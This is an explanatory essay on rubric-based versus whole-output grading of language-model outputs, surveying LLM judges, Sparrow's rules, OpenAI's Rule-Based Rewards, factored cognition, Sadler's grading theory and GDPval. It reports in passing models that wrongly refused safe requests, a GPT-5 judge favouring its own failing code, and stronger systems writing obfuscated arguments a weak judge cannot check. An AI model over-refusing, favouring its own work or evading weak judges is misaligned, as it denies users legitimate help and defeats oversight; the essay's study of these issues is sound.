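# Whether Checking Local Rubric Criteria Is Easier Than Judging Whole Outputs

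## What rubric checking is and what "easier" could mean

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging a piece of work. In rubric checking, a judge, who may be a person or another language model, decides whether an AI model's output satisfies each criterion, and a fixed rule turns these verdicts into a score. The alternative is to give one verdict on the whole output. For tasks such as medical advice or research reports, where no program can test whether an answer is right, developers use rubric checking to compare models and to reward them during training. Much of the method's appeal depends on the assumption that checking each criterion is easier than judging the whole output, so that a judge too weak to judge the whole can still check the criteria. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they mean different things by "easier".

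Rubric checking came from schools. In the 1980s, teachers developed the 6+1 Trait writing rubrics, which score ideas, organization, word choice and other traits separately. Suskie (2023) traces these rubrics to Paul Diederich's earlier work on essay grading. By 1997 rubrics were "all the rage" among educators, according to ASCD's *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997). Language-model researchers at first mostly collected overall judgments and preference scores. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) dates the turn to explicit criteria to about 2022 and 2023, with work such as Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against written principles. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards of 2024, which turned natural-language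 rules directly into training rewards, and later methods that generate a separate rubric for every prompt. In 2026, Chen and colleagues find rubrics in benchmarks, in training rewards, and inside agents that write their own criteria.

### Why people want weak judges

Language models took over much of the grading after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The paper also found that model judges favoured longer answers, answers in a certain position, and their own writing.

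A strong judge is expensive to use in reinforcement learning because training requires scoring many long outputs, each against several criteria. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore tried a judge with 1.7 billion parameters in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used a small classifier, trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, to read the judge's verdicts from its internal states. Training on this judge's rewards raised a model's science rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. With an ordinary 8-billion-parameter judge, the model reached 0.594 and the judging took 10.7 times as long.

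The other reason comes from scalable oversight, the safety problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces scalable oversight partly to iterated amplification, a 2018 proposal to build the training signal for a hard question out of answers to easier subquestions. Using rubrics for everyday grading reflects the same hope that answers to easier questions can be combined to answer a harder one.

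For oversight, a weak judge is one less capable at the task than the model whose output it evaluates. A cheap judge is not necessarily weak in this sense. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 real Brazilian Portuguese chats, used Gemini 3 Flash to grade sixteen models, from the tiny Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2. Gemini was presumably stronger than some of them and weaker than others, so a good average over all sixteen is little evidence that it can judge models stronger than itself.

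### One answer, judged three ways

In an invented example, a parent tells a chatbot that her three-year-old weighs 14 kg and has had a fever of 38.7 °C since the morning, and asks how much paracetamol syrup to give. The syrup contains 120 mg per 5 ml. The chatbot answers that she can give 7.5 ml per dose, with at least four hours between doses and no more than four doses in 24 hours. It also suggests giving the child plenty to drink and calling the doctor if the fever lasts more than three days or the child becomes hard to wake.

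In a whole-output judgment, the judge reads the question and the answer and gives a single score, such as 7 out of 10. The judge decides what matters, checks it and weighs it in one step. The judge may add an explanation, but nobody can be sure that the score was based on it.

Suppose a doctor has written five weighted criteria. In joint checking, the judge gets the question, the answer and all five criteria in one call and returns five verdicts. In isolated checking, it gets the question and the answer in five separate calls, each with one criterion.

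| Criterion | Weight | Joint checking | Isolated checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The dose is between 10 and 15 mg per kg of body weight | 3 | yes | yes |
| 2. The answer gives the minimum gap between doses and the daily limit | 2 | yes | yes |
| 3. It warns that other fever remedies may contain paracetamol | 2 | no | no |
| 4. It names at least two signs that call for urgent help | 2 | yes | no |
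| 5. A parent without medical training could follow it | 1 | yes | yes |
| Weighted score | 10 | 8 | 6 |

The score here is the usual weighted sum, (w₁b₁ + … + wₙbₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ), where bᵢ is 1 if the answer satisfies criterion i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is that criterion's weight. This gives 0.8 and 0.6. Under another possible rule, where the answer must satisfy every criterion to pass, it fails both times.

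The two columns differ on criterion 4. A child who is hard to wake needs urgent help, while a fever of more than three days arguably needs only an appointment. A judge that has just marked two other criteria as met may be more likely to accept the second sign (called a halo effect in human grading), or the difference may be random variation between runs.

The five criteria also require very different amounts of work. For criterion 2, the judge only has to find one sentence. For criterion 1, it has to calculate that 7.5 ml holds 180 mg, or 12.9 mg per kg. For criterion 3, it has to read the whole output to confirm that something is missing, and criterion 5 depends on an impression of the whole text. Strictly speaking, a local check should need only the criterion and the relevant part of the output, so criterion 5 hardly counts as one.

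People can make a check more local by doing the hard part beforehand. For the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), domain experts write assertions about a document and verify them in advance. The judge never sees the document and decides only whether the output states the assertion. A pharmacist could do the same for criterion 1 by rewriting it as "gives a dose between 6 and 8.5 ml". This makes the judge's task much easier, but the pharmacist now has the difficult task of working out the acceptable range.

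### Two uses of "holistic"

Many papers call one side of this comparison "holistic", a word that covers two different procedures. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) cites the education researcher Susan Brookhart, who calls a rubric holistic when the rater applies all criteria at the same time and analytic when the rater applies each one separately. A single overall mark fits her definition of holistic, and joint checking more or less fits it too.

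*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric grading, uses "holistic" for a single score over several criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses "whole-rubric (holistic)" for a judge that reads all the criteria at once but still returns a verdict on each. So when a "holistic" judge does worse than a per-criterion one, the result may mean that overall scores are unreliable, or only that criteria judged in one prompt interfere with each other.

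A judge can use a rubric and still give a single overall verdict. In Malaquias Junior and colleagues' holistic condition, the judge reads a checklist and then returns one mark from 1 to 10. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave the holistic judge a rubric and told it not to break the answer into parts, but added that this instruction constrains only what the judge writes, not what it computes. A model may well split the task without writing out the parts.

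"Whole-output judgment" is the safer term for a single overall verdict, whether or not the judge sees a rubric. Joint and isolated checking both give a verdict on each criterion and differ only in how many criteria the judge checks per call.

### Four meanings of "easier"

One meaning of "easier" is that the job takes less capability. Malaquias Junior and colleagues claim that "weaker and cheaper judges suffice" because each decision is a plain yes or no. Their evidence is that three judges from different companies came to agree on how to rank the sixteen models. With whole-output marks, the two judges that differed most gave the same rank to only 7 of the 16 models. With joint checking that rose to 14, and to all 16 once the researchers had filtered out about a third of the criteria. The filter used the same three judges' verdicts on the same sixteen models, so 14 is the fairer figure. Nobody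 compared the judges with experts, so they may have made the same mistakes.

"Easier" can also mean fewer errors per verdict. Error rates are hard to compare across the two tasks because random guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right but only one in ten marks out of ten. Using more criteria also creates more chances to err. If a judge is right on each criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five paracetamol criteria right 77% of the time. With thirteen criteria, roughly the average in *Prosa* before filtering, it gets them all right 51% of the time.

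Someone who has to rely on the score will care more about whether rubric checking improves agreement with experts on the overall verdict. Testing this requires outputs that experts have also judged as wholes. Huynh and colleagues used such a set for instruction-following, in which three experts rated each output from 1 to 5 and answered yes/no questions about it.

"Easier" could also mean less expensive. Isolated checking sends the same answer to the judge once per criterion, which Rao and Callison-Burch note multiplies the number of requests but raises the cost far less. Joint checking needs one call, and with Gemini 3 Flash as judge, a full run of *Prosa* costs about $2.10 per model. These costs exclude writing the rubric, which may be the largest expense in medicine or law.

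A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, checking each criterion separately might reduce errors but cost more, and a cheap judge might agree with other cheap judges but miss things a doctor would notice.

### How researchers measure agreement

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the label, which usually comes from a person. It misleads when some answers are much more common than others. On HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot replies with human ratings, a constant prediction matched 60.0% of the ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch ran three language models on the same set, one criterion at a time, and the models matched between 39.2% and 54.6%.

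Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on satisfied criteria and the accuracy on unsatisfied ones, so that blind guessing gives 50%. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 break a rule. Judge A catches 63 of the violations and wrongly flags 133 other responses, while judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. B has the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, but A has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% against 75%. A judge that never reported a violation would have an accuracy of 92%, higher than either.

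Collot and colleagues also show that a judge's errors shrink the measured difference between two models' violation rates. The measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by (2 × balanced accuracy − 1), so judge A would measure a true gap of 10 points as about 6, and judge B as about 5. This holds only if the judge errs at the same rates on both models, which is not guaranteed. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had GPT-5 decide whether code would pass given tests. It was right 97% of the time, but it wrongly passed its own failing code at about 20 times the rate for failing code from unrelated models.

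Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what two raters would reach by chance, given how often each says yes. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), two groups of human annotators agreed on 90.4% of criterion verdicts, for a kappa of 0.808. Collot and colleagues object that kappa, too, shifts with how common each answer is. Their example supports the objection, since the counts above give a kappa of 0.38 for judge A and 0.42 for judge B, the reverse of their order by balanced accuracy. On ordered scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes near misses less than larger disagreements.

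Two more measures apply to overall scores. Correlation with human scores measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the experts', and mean absolute error is the average gap in points between the judge's scores and the experts'. If a doctor gives four answers 4, 6, 7 and 9 and the judge gives them 2, 4, 5 and 7, the correlation is perfect and the mean absolute error is 2. That judge is suitable for ranking models but not for applying a pass mark, because it scores every answer 2 points lower than the doctor does.

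### Two claims that need separate evidence

The case for rubric checking combines two claims, that a judge can get each criterion right and that applying the aggregation rule to the right answers gives the verdict an expert would give on the whole output. Labels on single criteria, such as those of Peng and colleagues, can test only the first claim. Even if a judge got every criterion right, the combined verdict could still differ from the expert's.

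The paracetamol rubric shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. If the answer had also said to repeat the dose after an hour if the fever has not come down, a judge could still find the correct dose, the four-hour gap and the daily limit in the text, but a doctor would reject the answer at once. A rubric with the single line "the advice is medically sound" fails in the opposite way, because it matches the doctor's verdict exactly but is no easier to check than the whole answer is to judge.

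Real data have the same problem. Huynh and colleagues had to pair overall essay scores from one dataset with scores for individual criteria from another. Raters in the second dataset scored "conventions", which raters in the first had been told to ignore. The two sets of scores could therefore disagree even if every verdict was correct.

Agreement on the total does not prove that the individual checks were right, either. If a judge wrongly passes criterion 3 and wrongly fails criterion 2, the weights cancel and the total stays the same. A user who only wants a ranking may not mind, but a developer who uses the verdicts to decide what to fix will fix the wrong thing. Neither claim covers training. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compares its judges' verdicts with human labels, and notes that it did not test whether the more accurate judge would also train a better agent.

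## The case that small checks are easier

The argument for small checks has five steps, which researchers have been putting into words since 2018.

1. A small check needs less context. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, kept their rules "short and standalone" so that a rater could understand each one without reading the others.
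2. It needs less knowledge. Ought (2018), a non-profit research group, wanted to break hard thinking into pieces that "individuals who don't know the big picture" could supervise. Anyone who can read can tell whether the paracetamol answer gives a minimum gap between doses.
3. It involves no weighing of unlike qualities. A judge that gives one overall score "must collapse multiple dimensions of quality into a single decision", as Malaquias Junior and colleagues put it. A judge that checks one criterion never has to decide how far clear writing makes up for a missing warning, because the aggregation rule settles that in advance.
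4. Its errors are easier to find and correct. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, compared their judge's verdicts on each criterion with labelled examples and reworded the prompt wherever it went wrong. Each correction then applied to all the data at once.
5. Many cheap checks can therefore replace one expert reading. Ought (2020) hoped that "naive judges" would eventually "spot-check complex arguments from domain experts" in fields the judges did not know.

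### Sparrow and its rules

Glaese and colleagues, at DeepMind, applied the idea to Sparrow, a chatbot that answers factual questions and shows search results as evidence. They divided "helpful, correct and harmless" into 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". A rater saw one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and reported whether it had. The researchers trained a model on these verdicts to estimate the probability that a dialogue broke a given rule, and used its estimates as part of Sparrow's training reward. After training, people who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

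The researchers also tested whether specific rules were better than a general one. They collected 1,078 dialogues with an untrained version of the chatbot. In half, participants tried to make it break one specific rule about harm, and in the other half they tried to make it break a general rule against harmful statements. Other raters then judged the dialogues against the general rule and every specific one, with two raters for each rule.

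Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which uses the same scale as kappa), was 0.53 on whether a dialogue broke any of the specific rules and 0.37 on whether the same dialogue broke the general rule. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, so this is fair evidence that narrow questions make raters more consistent. It is weaker evidence that they make raters more accurate, because there was no independent record of which dialogues were harmful. The narrow questions also covered less than the general one. In at least 19 (about 3%) of the dialogues that targeted the general rule, the chatbot did harm that no specific rule mentioned.

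Automatic classifiers showed a similar gain. The researchers measured them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random rule-breaking dialogue above a random acceptable one. A classifier that checked each rule separately reached 0.85, compared with 0.77 for one that judged safety as a whole. With half the training data, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69. But the researchers also trained the two classifiers differently, so some of the gain may not come from splitting the judgment into rules. Later controlled comparisons try to avoid this problem.

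Sparrow's developers also kept whole-output judgment. Raters chose the best of several replies, and the training reward combined these preferences with the rule scores.

### Rule-Based Rewards and the size of the grader

Two years later, Mu and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model do the checking. They wrote 21 yes/no propositions about a reply, for example that it contains a short apology or criticizes the user's request. Their reason was that language models "demonstrate higher accuracy when asked to classify specific, individual tasks" than when they rate a reply against a long policy. They state this as an observation, not as an experimental result.

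OpenAI's policy determines which kind of reply a request should get: a brief refusal, a gentler refusal for someone at risk of self-harm, or full help. A grader model estimates the probability φᵢ that each proposition is true of the reply. The training reward is then

R = R₀ + w₁φ₁ + … + wₙφₙ

where R₀ is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human preferences about helpfulness. (The sum also includes a few combinations of propositions, such as "ideal reply".) To find the weights, the researchers generated four replies to each request, one ideal and three flawed in known ways, and adjusted the weights until better replies scored higher.

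They also labelled 518 replies by hand, tuned the grader's prompts on them, and measured how often graders of four sizes judged the propositions correctly. The last three columns of the table show how often the combined reward ranked a flawed reply above the ideal one.

| Grader's training compute, relative to the largest | Propositions judged correctly | Ranking errors, brief refusals | Ranking errors, gentle refusals | Ranking errors, full help |
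|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| 0.1% | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| 100% (about GPT-4's size) | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The proposition accuracies are evidence against the idea that weak judges suffice. The paper gives spotting an apology as an example of an easy task, yet the second-largest grader got it right only 66.9% of the time, against 90.9% for the largest. When judging whether a reply says that the model cannot comply, the second-largest scored 29.1% and the largest 98.3%. Small models have improved since 2024, so these figures show that capability mattered, but not which judges are too weak today.

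Some of the high scores mean little. On the check for threatening language, the smallest grader was right 2.9% of the time and the next two about 97.6%. This is probably because almost none of the replies were threatening, the smallest grader labeled nearly all of them as threatening, and the other two labeled nearly all of them as not threatening.

A grader that was wrong about a quarter of the propositions still ranked a flawed reply above the ideal one at most 5.4% of the time. The fitted weights may be one reason, because a grader that is reliably wrong about a proposition is as informative as one that is reliably right if the weight has the opposite sign. But the researchers generated these replies to have or lack the features that the propositions describe, so real replies are likely to be harder to rank.

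The largest grader's lowest score, 82.9%, was on whether a reply was "complete and accurate", which is close to judging the whole output. Mu and colleagues accept that their method suits behaviour that divides into "explicit, easy-to-judge propositions". For an essay, they suggest using rules for things like slang and leaving overall coherence to human preferences.

The training results mostly support the step about correcting errors. Team members judged the finished models without knowing which was which. The model trained with Rule-Based Rewards avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and wrongly refused 3.0% of safe requests. A model trained on human ratings from 1 to 7 never produced unsafe content but wrongly refused 15.3% of safe requests. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness, was 97.1 for the first model and 91.7 for the second. A third model with no safety training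 data scored 95.8, so training on the human ratings lowered the score.

The researchers traced part of the problem to the ratings. Too few of the rated examples showed a bad refusal of a safe request, and the first model trained on them refused every safe request in the test. They found this out only after training and had to replace some examples by hand. Separate propositions had the advantage of letting them penalize such refusals directly. But the comparison also replaced human judges with a model, so it does not show that the propositions were easier to judge.

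### The argument in 2026

Malaquias Junior and colleagues argue that cheap judges suffice because each verdict is "local to one criterion and therefore simpler to elicit". When their three judge models gave overall scores, two ranked GPT-5.2 first, and the third, Gemini 3 Flash, ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, a model from its own family. When they checked rubric criteria instead, all three ranked GPT-5.2 first.

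Counting matching ranks makes the improvement look larger than it was. The average rank correlation between judges was already 0.986 with overall marks, and rubric checking without the filter raised it to 0.998. Unfiltered rubric checking also did not separate the models more clearly. The average gap between neighbouring models was 2.22 points, compared with 2.24 for overall marks.

A strong model, GPT-5.2, had also done much of the work in advance. It wrote the criteria after reading three good answers to each question, including one of its own, so a cheap judge only had to compare new answers with that list. This may be a sensible division of labour, but it makes GPT-5.2's first place less impressive. The judges may also have agreed partly because they all used criteria written by the same model.

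*Prosa* relies on joint checking. The grading prompt in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) is closer to the original argument. It contains one rubric item with worked examples and requires the grader to cite the evidence for its verdict, which helps a person find mistakes. But in isolated checking like this, the grader still has to read the whole response and the preceding conversation.

### Factored cognition

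A more general hypothesis called factored cognition underlies this argument. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes it as breaking down reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Ought set out to test the idea with human participants. A rubric splits a judgment once, into a list, while factored cognition allows each piece to be split again until someone with very little context can do it. Iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano proposed, depends on hard questions dividing in this way.

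Ought's first experiments were about answering questions. In 2018, groups of seven to ten people worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, generally with 90 seconds for each piece of the work. The groups needed at least one to two hours for questions that take one person five to ten minutes. In another format, people spent ten minutes each on a mathematics or programming puzzle and left notes for the next person. After 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, they had solved four. Ought treated these experiments as trials of its methods and concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

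Ought then turned to judging, in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Whether the claim was true or false, the expert built an argument for it from subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against each step. Participants saw one step at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

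The analysis covers 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Participants who saw only a claim did no better than chance. With quotations and subclaims, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected the other 14 true claims. Its accuracy was 69%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

Even this modest result depends on choices that Ought made after seeing the data. At least four people judged each step, and their estimates often differed widely, so Ought had to decide how to combine them and where to set the pass mark. Two other reasonable settings gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. A simpler version with quotations but no subclaims reached 65%, and Ought could not tell whether adding subclaims had helped.

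The experiment shows that short extracts carry some information about a longer text. But no participant judged a claim after reading the whole review, which might be only 5,000 characters long, so the experiment does not show that judging extracts is easier than reading the text.

One mistake involved the false claim that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which suggested teenagers. Elsewhere the review made clear that they were older and that one had graduated from college, but this evidence was too scattered to fit into a short quotation. Judges also often failed to notice that evidence was missing. Conversely, a review could spend two paragraphs showing that a film was good without stating it in any single sentence.

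### Clause-by-clause checks of long summaries

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared small checks with overall ratings of the same 120 summaries, some of science-fiction stories and some of biomedical articles. Both methods assessed only whether a summary was faithful to its source. For the overall ratings, three people scored each summary as a whole, from 1 to 100 for the stories and on a five-point scale for the articles. For the small checks, three people marked each clause as faithful or not, and the summary's score was the percentage of faithful clauses.

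Raters' scores were much closer together when they judged individual clauses. On a 100-point scale, the average standard deviation between raters fell from 14.0 to 7.8, and for the stories from 18.5 to 6.8. Both methods ranked the summarizing systems in the same order. Raters could also skip half the clauses and produce nearly the same ranking of summaries (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores), although the spread between raters rose by 30 to 40%. This supports the hope that several small, easy checks can replace a complete reading.

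However, part of the fall in spread comes from averaging. If a rater marks each of n clauses as faithful with probability p, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the total is 100 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If raters marked each clause of a 20-clause summary as faithful with probability 0.8, without reading it, the standard deviation of their totals would be about 9 points, not much more than the 7.8 that Krishna and colleagues found. Close totals are therefore poor evidence that raters agree about which clauses are wrong.

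Another part of the study gives better evidence. The researchers altered 50 clauses to make them false and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Raters judged 93% of the clauses correctly, with a kappa of 0.71, so they were not guessing. But nobody gave overall ratings in this test, so it cannot show which method catches more errors.

Judging individual clauses did not save the raters much reading either. Almost all of them said they had to read the entire source, typically several thousand words, before they could judge a clause. Highlighting the relevant sentences barely changed accuracy, though it sped up judgments of the first few clauses. Krishna and colleagues add that their findings may not hold for coherence, or for whether a summary includes the important points.

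### What has to be true

For the argument to work as a general case for rubric checking, three premises have to hold.

1. The criteria are truly local. The film review and the long summaries show how a short question can still depend on a whole text. A criterion can also be as hard to check as the original task, for example when a stronger system writes an obfuscated argument, whose flaw the judge cannot locate in any one step.

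2. The verdicts are independent. Chen and colleagues make "mutually independent units" part of their definition of a rubric, but well-separated criteria do not guarantee separate verdicts. One verdict must not influence another, and the judge's mistakes must not all have the same cause. If single verdicts have error variance σ² and their errors have correlation ρ, the average of n verdicts has error variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With 20 independent verdicts, this is a twentieth of σ². With a correlation of 0.3, it is about a third of σ², so 20 checks are worth only about three independent ones.

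3. The sum tracks quality. The list must include everything that matters, and the aggregation rule must weigh it as an expert would. Sparrow's raters found harms that were on no list. Krishna and colleagues gave every clause equal weight, while noting that some facts in a medical summary are critical. A summary with 19 faithful clauses and one wrong dose would score 95%.

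## The case for judging the whole output

Defenders of whole-output judgment doubt that a sum of criterion verdicts can track quality, because quality often depends on how the parts of a work fit together. Suppose a consultant's report recommends either buying or leasing a machine, and its cost analysis assumes one or the other. The report is sound only if the two match. Let b₁ be 1 if the report recommends buying and 0 if it recommends leasing, let b₂ be 1 if the analysis assumes buying and 0 if it assumes leasing, and let the score be w₁b₁ + w₂b₂. A report that recommends and assumes buying should outscore one that recommends leasing but assumes buying, so w₁ + w₂ > w₂, which makes w₁ positive. A report that recommends and assumes leasing should outscore one that recommends buying but assumes leasing, so 0 > w₁. No value of w₁ meets both conditions.

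The rubric's author can add a criterion that the recommendation must match the analysis, but the judge then has to understand both parts, so the check is less local. A work with ten parts has 45 pairs that could contradict each other, and the author has to guess which pairs will matter.

Experts also often recognize good work before they can say what makes it good. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote of such tacit knowledge that "we can know more than we can tell". An editor may see at once that an article fails but need an hour to work out why. A rubric contains only what the expert could put into words, usually before seeing the work.

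A fixed list can also leave out what matters in a particular case. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, describes two rules of German examination law that address this problem. Examiners must not mark a defensible, well-argued solution wrong because it departs from the model answer, and they must not count the same error twice. Suppose a student wrongly decides early on that a contract is void and then reasons correctly from there. A judge that compares each later step with the model answer, without considering the student's earlier decision, would deduct points every time.

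Finally, splitting the rubric may be unnecessary. A capable judge with the full rubric in one prompt can attend to each item. A judge that checks one criterion at a time lacks the others, which help to show where one criterion ends and the next begins. The research organization RAND advises using a single rubric prompt.

### Sadler's objection to preset criteria

D. Royce Sadler, an Australian education researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in his work on university grading. In analytic grading, a teacher judges a work on criteria fixed beforehand and combines the results. In holistic grading, as Sadler uses the term, the teacher first judges the work as a whole and then explains that judgment by citing whichever criteria matter for that work.

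In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) argues that scoring separate criteria and judging the whole work can give different results, even when a careful expert does both. A teacher may rate a work highly on every criterion but judge it mediocre overall, or find a work brilliant although it is outstanding on only some criteria. Teachers who notice the mismatch may adjust the criterion marks until the total looks right. The mark sheet then resembles analytic grading, although the overall impression determined the grade.

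Part of his explanation is that graders draw on a large pool of possible criteria and use only a few at a time. They don't think about the rest until a work violates one. Nobody grading history essays lists "does not invent a battle" as a criterion, but a teacher who finds an invented battle is unlikely to ignore it.

Criteria are also vague, and they overlap. A teacher who tries to define "coherence" needs terms such as "logical order" or "clear links", which also call for judgment. Splitting these terms again makes the list longer without removing the need for judgment.

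In *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, Sadler (1989) describes qualitative judgments as ones that no formula can reduce to something a non-expert could apply, which bears directly on weak judges. However, he limits the theory to work that teachers judge on multiple criteria, and says it is less relevant where an answer is simply correct or incorrect. The theory therefore gives little reason to object to checking a paracetamol dose separately.

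Sadler argues from the experience of grading, so his cases show that overall judgments and criterion marks can differ, but not how often they do or which is wrong. He trusts the overall judgment, but a defender of rubrics could say that the teacher was reacting to a dull style and that the criterion marks were fairer. Deciding between them requires an outside standard, such as whether a client would accept the work. Experiments with language models have since measured some losses in whole-output quality when rubrics are used.

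### What consistency is worth

Researchers in educational measurement, the field that studies tests and grading, usually reply that criteria make graders more consistent. In a 2007 review of 75 studies of scoring rubrics, Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially when they are analytic (scoring each criterion separately), specific to the topic, and accompanied by sample answers or grader training.

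Nagl reaches the same view nearly two decades later, citing a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts using a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average. Grading sheets with binding points narrow the spread, but graders with the same rubric still differ in severity and read the same criteria differently. In one study, shared criteria alone did not make law marking consistent.

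Whole-output judgment has another route to consistency, which is to use more judges. If one judge's scores have reliability r, the average of k judges has reliability

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

provided their errors are independent. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability was 0.58 for one professor and 0.96 for the average of all 17, just as the formula predicts. By the same formula, three professors would reach 0.81. This costs three full expert readings, which is exactly what advocates of small checks hope to avoid, and it does nothing about biases that all the judges share.

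Jonsson and Svingby also found that rubrics do not by themselves make judgments more valid, meaning that the scores may still not measure what they are supposed to. This fits Sadler's objection. If a rubric leaves out originality, graders may agree more closely partly because they have all stopped scoring it. Greater agreement therefore supports rubric checking only if the rubric includes the qualities that matter.

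### Two benchmarks that compare finished work

Two prominent benchmarks rely on whole-output judgment, comparing the AI's work with a professional's. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI and other companies on work from 44 occupations, including legal briefs and nursing care plans. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and game design.

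| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 220 in the openly published set, about 7 hours' work each on average | 240, with a median of 11.5 hours' work |
| Judges | Experienced professionals from the same occupation | Trained workers and subject experts |
| Does the judge know which work is human? | No, although style may reveal it | Yes, it serves as the reference |
| Verdict | AI work is better, as good or worse | A reasonable client would reject it, accept it, or find it better than the human's |
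| Average time per judgment | Over an hour | 11.4 minutes |
| Agreement between judges | 71% | 94.4% |

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project and found them "often insufficient for capturing project completion". Work could meet every item on the list and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. They then had three evaluators judge each project as a whole, much as reviewers assess papers and grant proposals, and used the majority decision. This saved time because evaluators could go straight to a major fault without working through a long list, and could stop once they found one that made the work unusable. The researchers' experience supports Sadler's argument, but they describe the rubric trials only briefly and give no figures, so the size of the problem is unclear.

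The 94.4% agreement is weak evidence that evaluators recognized good work in the same way, because the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. The researchers reviewed every case in which an evaluator had accepted the AI's work, and two of them judged 50 random projects again and found none that an evaluator had wrongly rejected.

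When evaluators compared two AI outputs, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, and gave opposite verdicts in only 5.9% of cases. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement on whether to accept AI work to fall as the work improved, and it has since improved a great deal. If an agent succeeded on 40% of projects, evaluators would agree by chance only 52% of the time, so measuring agreement on its work would be a much harder test of whole-output judgment.

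Patwardhan and colleagues chose human comparison because the tasks were too complex to grade automatically. Experts considered structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance as well as correctness. The benchmark also has no ceiling, because researchers can replace the human work with stronger AI work as models improve. A rubric, by contrast, cannot distinguish between models once they all satisfy every item.

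The experts' written reasons give some indirect support to the view that lists miss things. Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort these reasons into specific faults, such as missing content, factual errors and broken formatting. For Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, these faults add up to about 15% of all comparisons, yet the experts preferred the human's work in about 52%. Some of the remaining reasons may have been unclear. But when other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's, a difference that a list of minimum requirements might not detect. In about 23% of these cases they thought GPT-5's work was better, so experts can also disagree when they judge whole outputs.

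### The rubric-based grader beside GDPval

OpenAI did write rubrics for GDPval, and its *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) credits them with adding "consistency and transparency" to the grading. Experts trained in rubric writing drafted the rubrics for the automated grader, other experts reviewed them, and a model helped refine them.

According to a later version of the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues, this grader receives the task, its reference files, two pieces of work and a rubric, and decides which work is better. It therefore judges whole outputs, with a rubric available. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The gap is larger than it looks because the measure counts a tie against a win as half an agreement. Random grading would score 50% if graders chose only between the two works,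 and 56% if they could also choose a tie. The automated grader's lead over chance was therefore about a quarter to a third smaller than the experts'.

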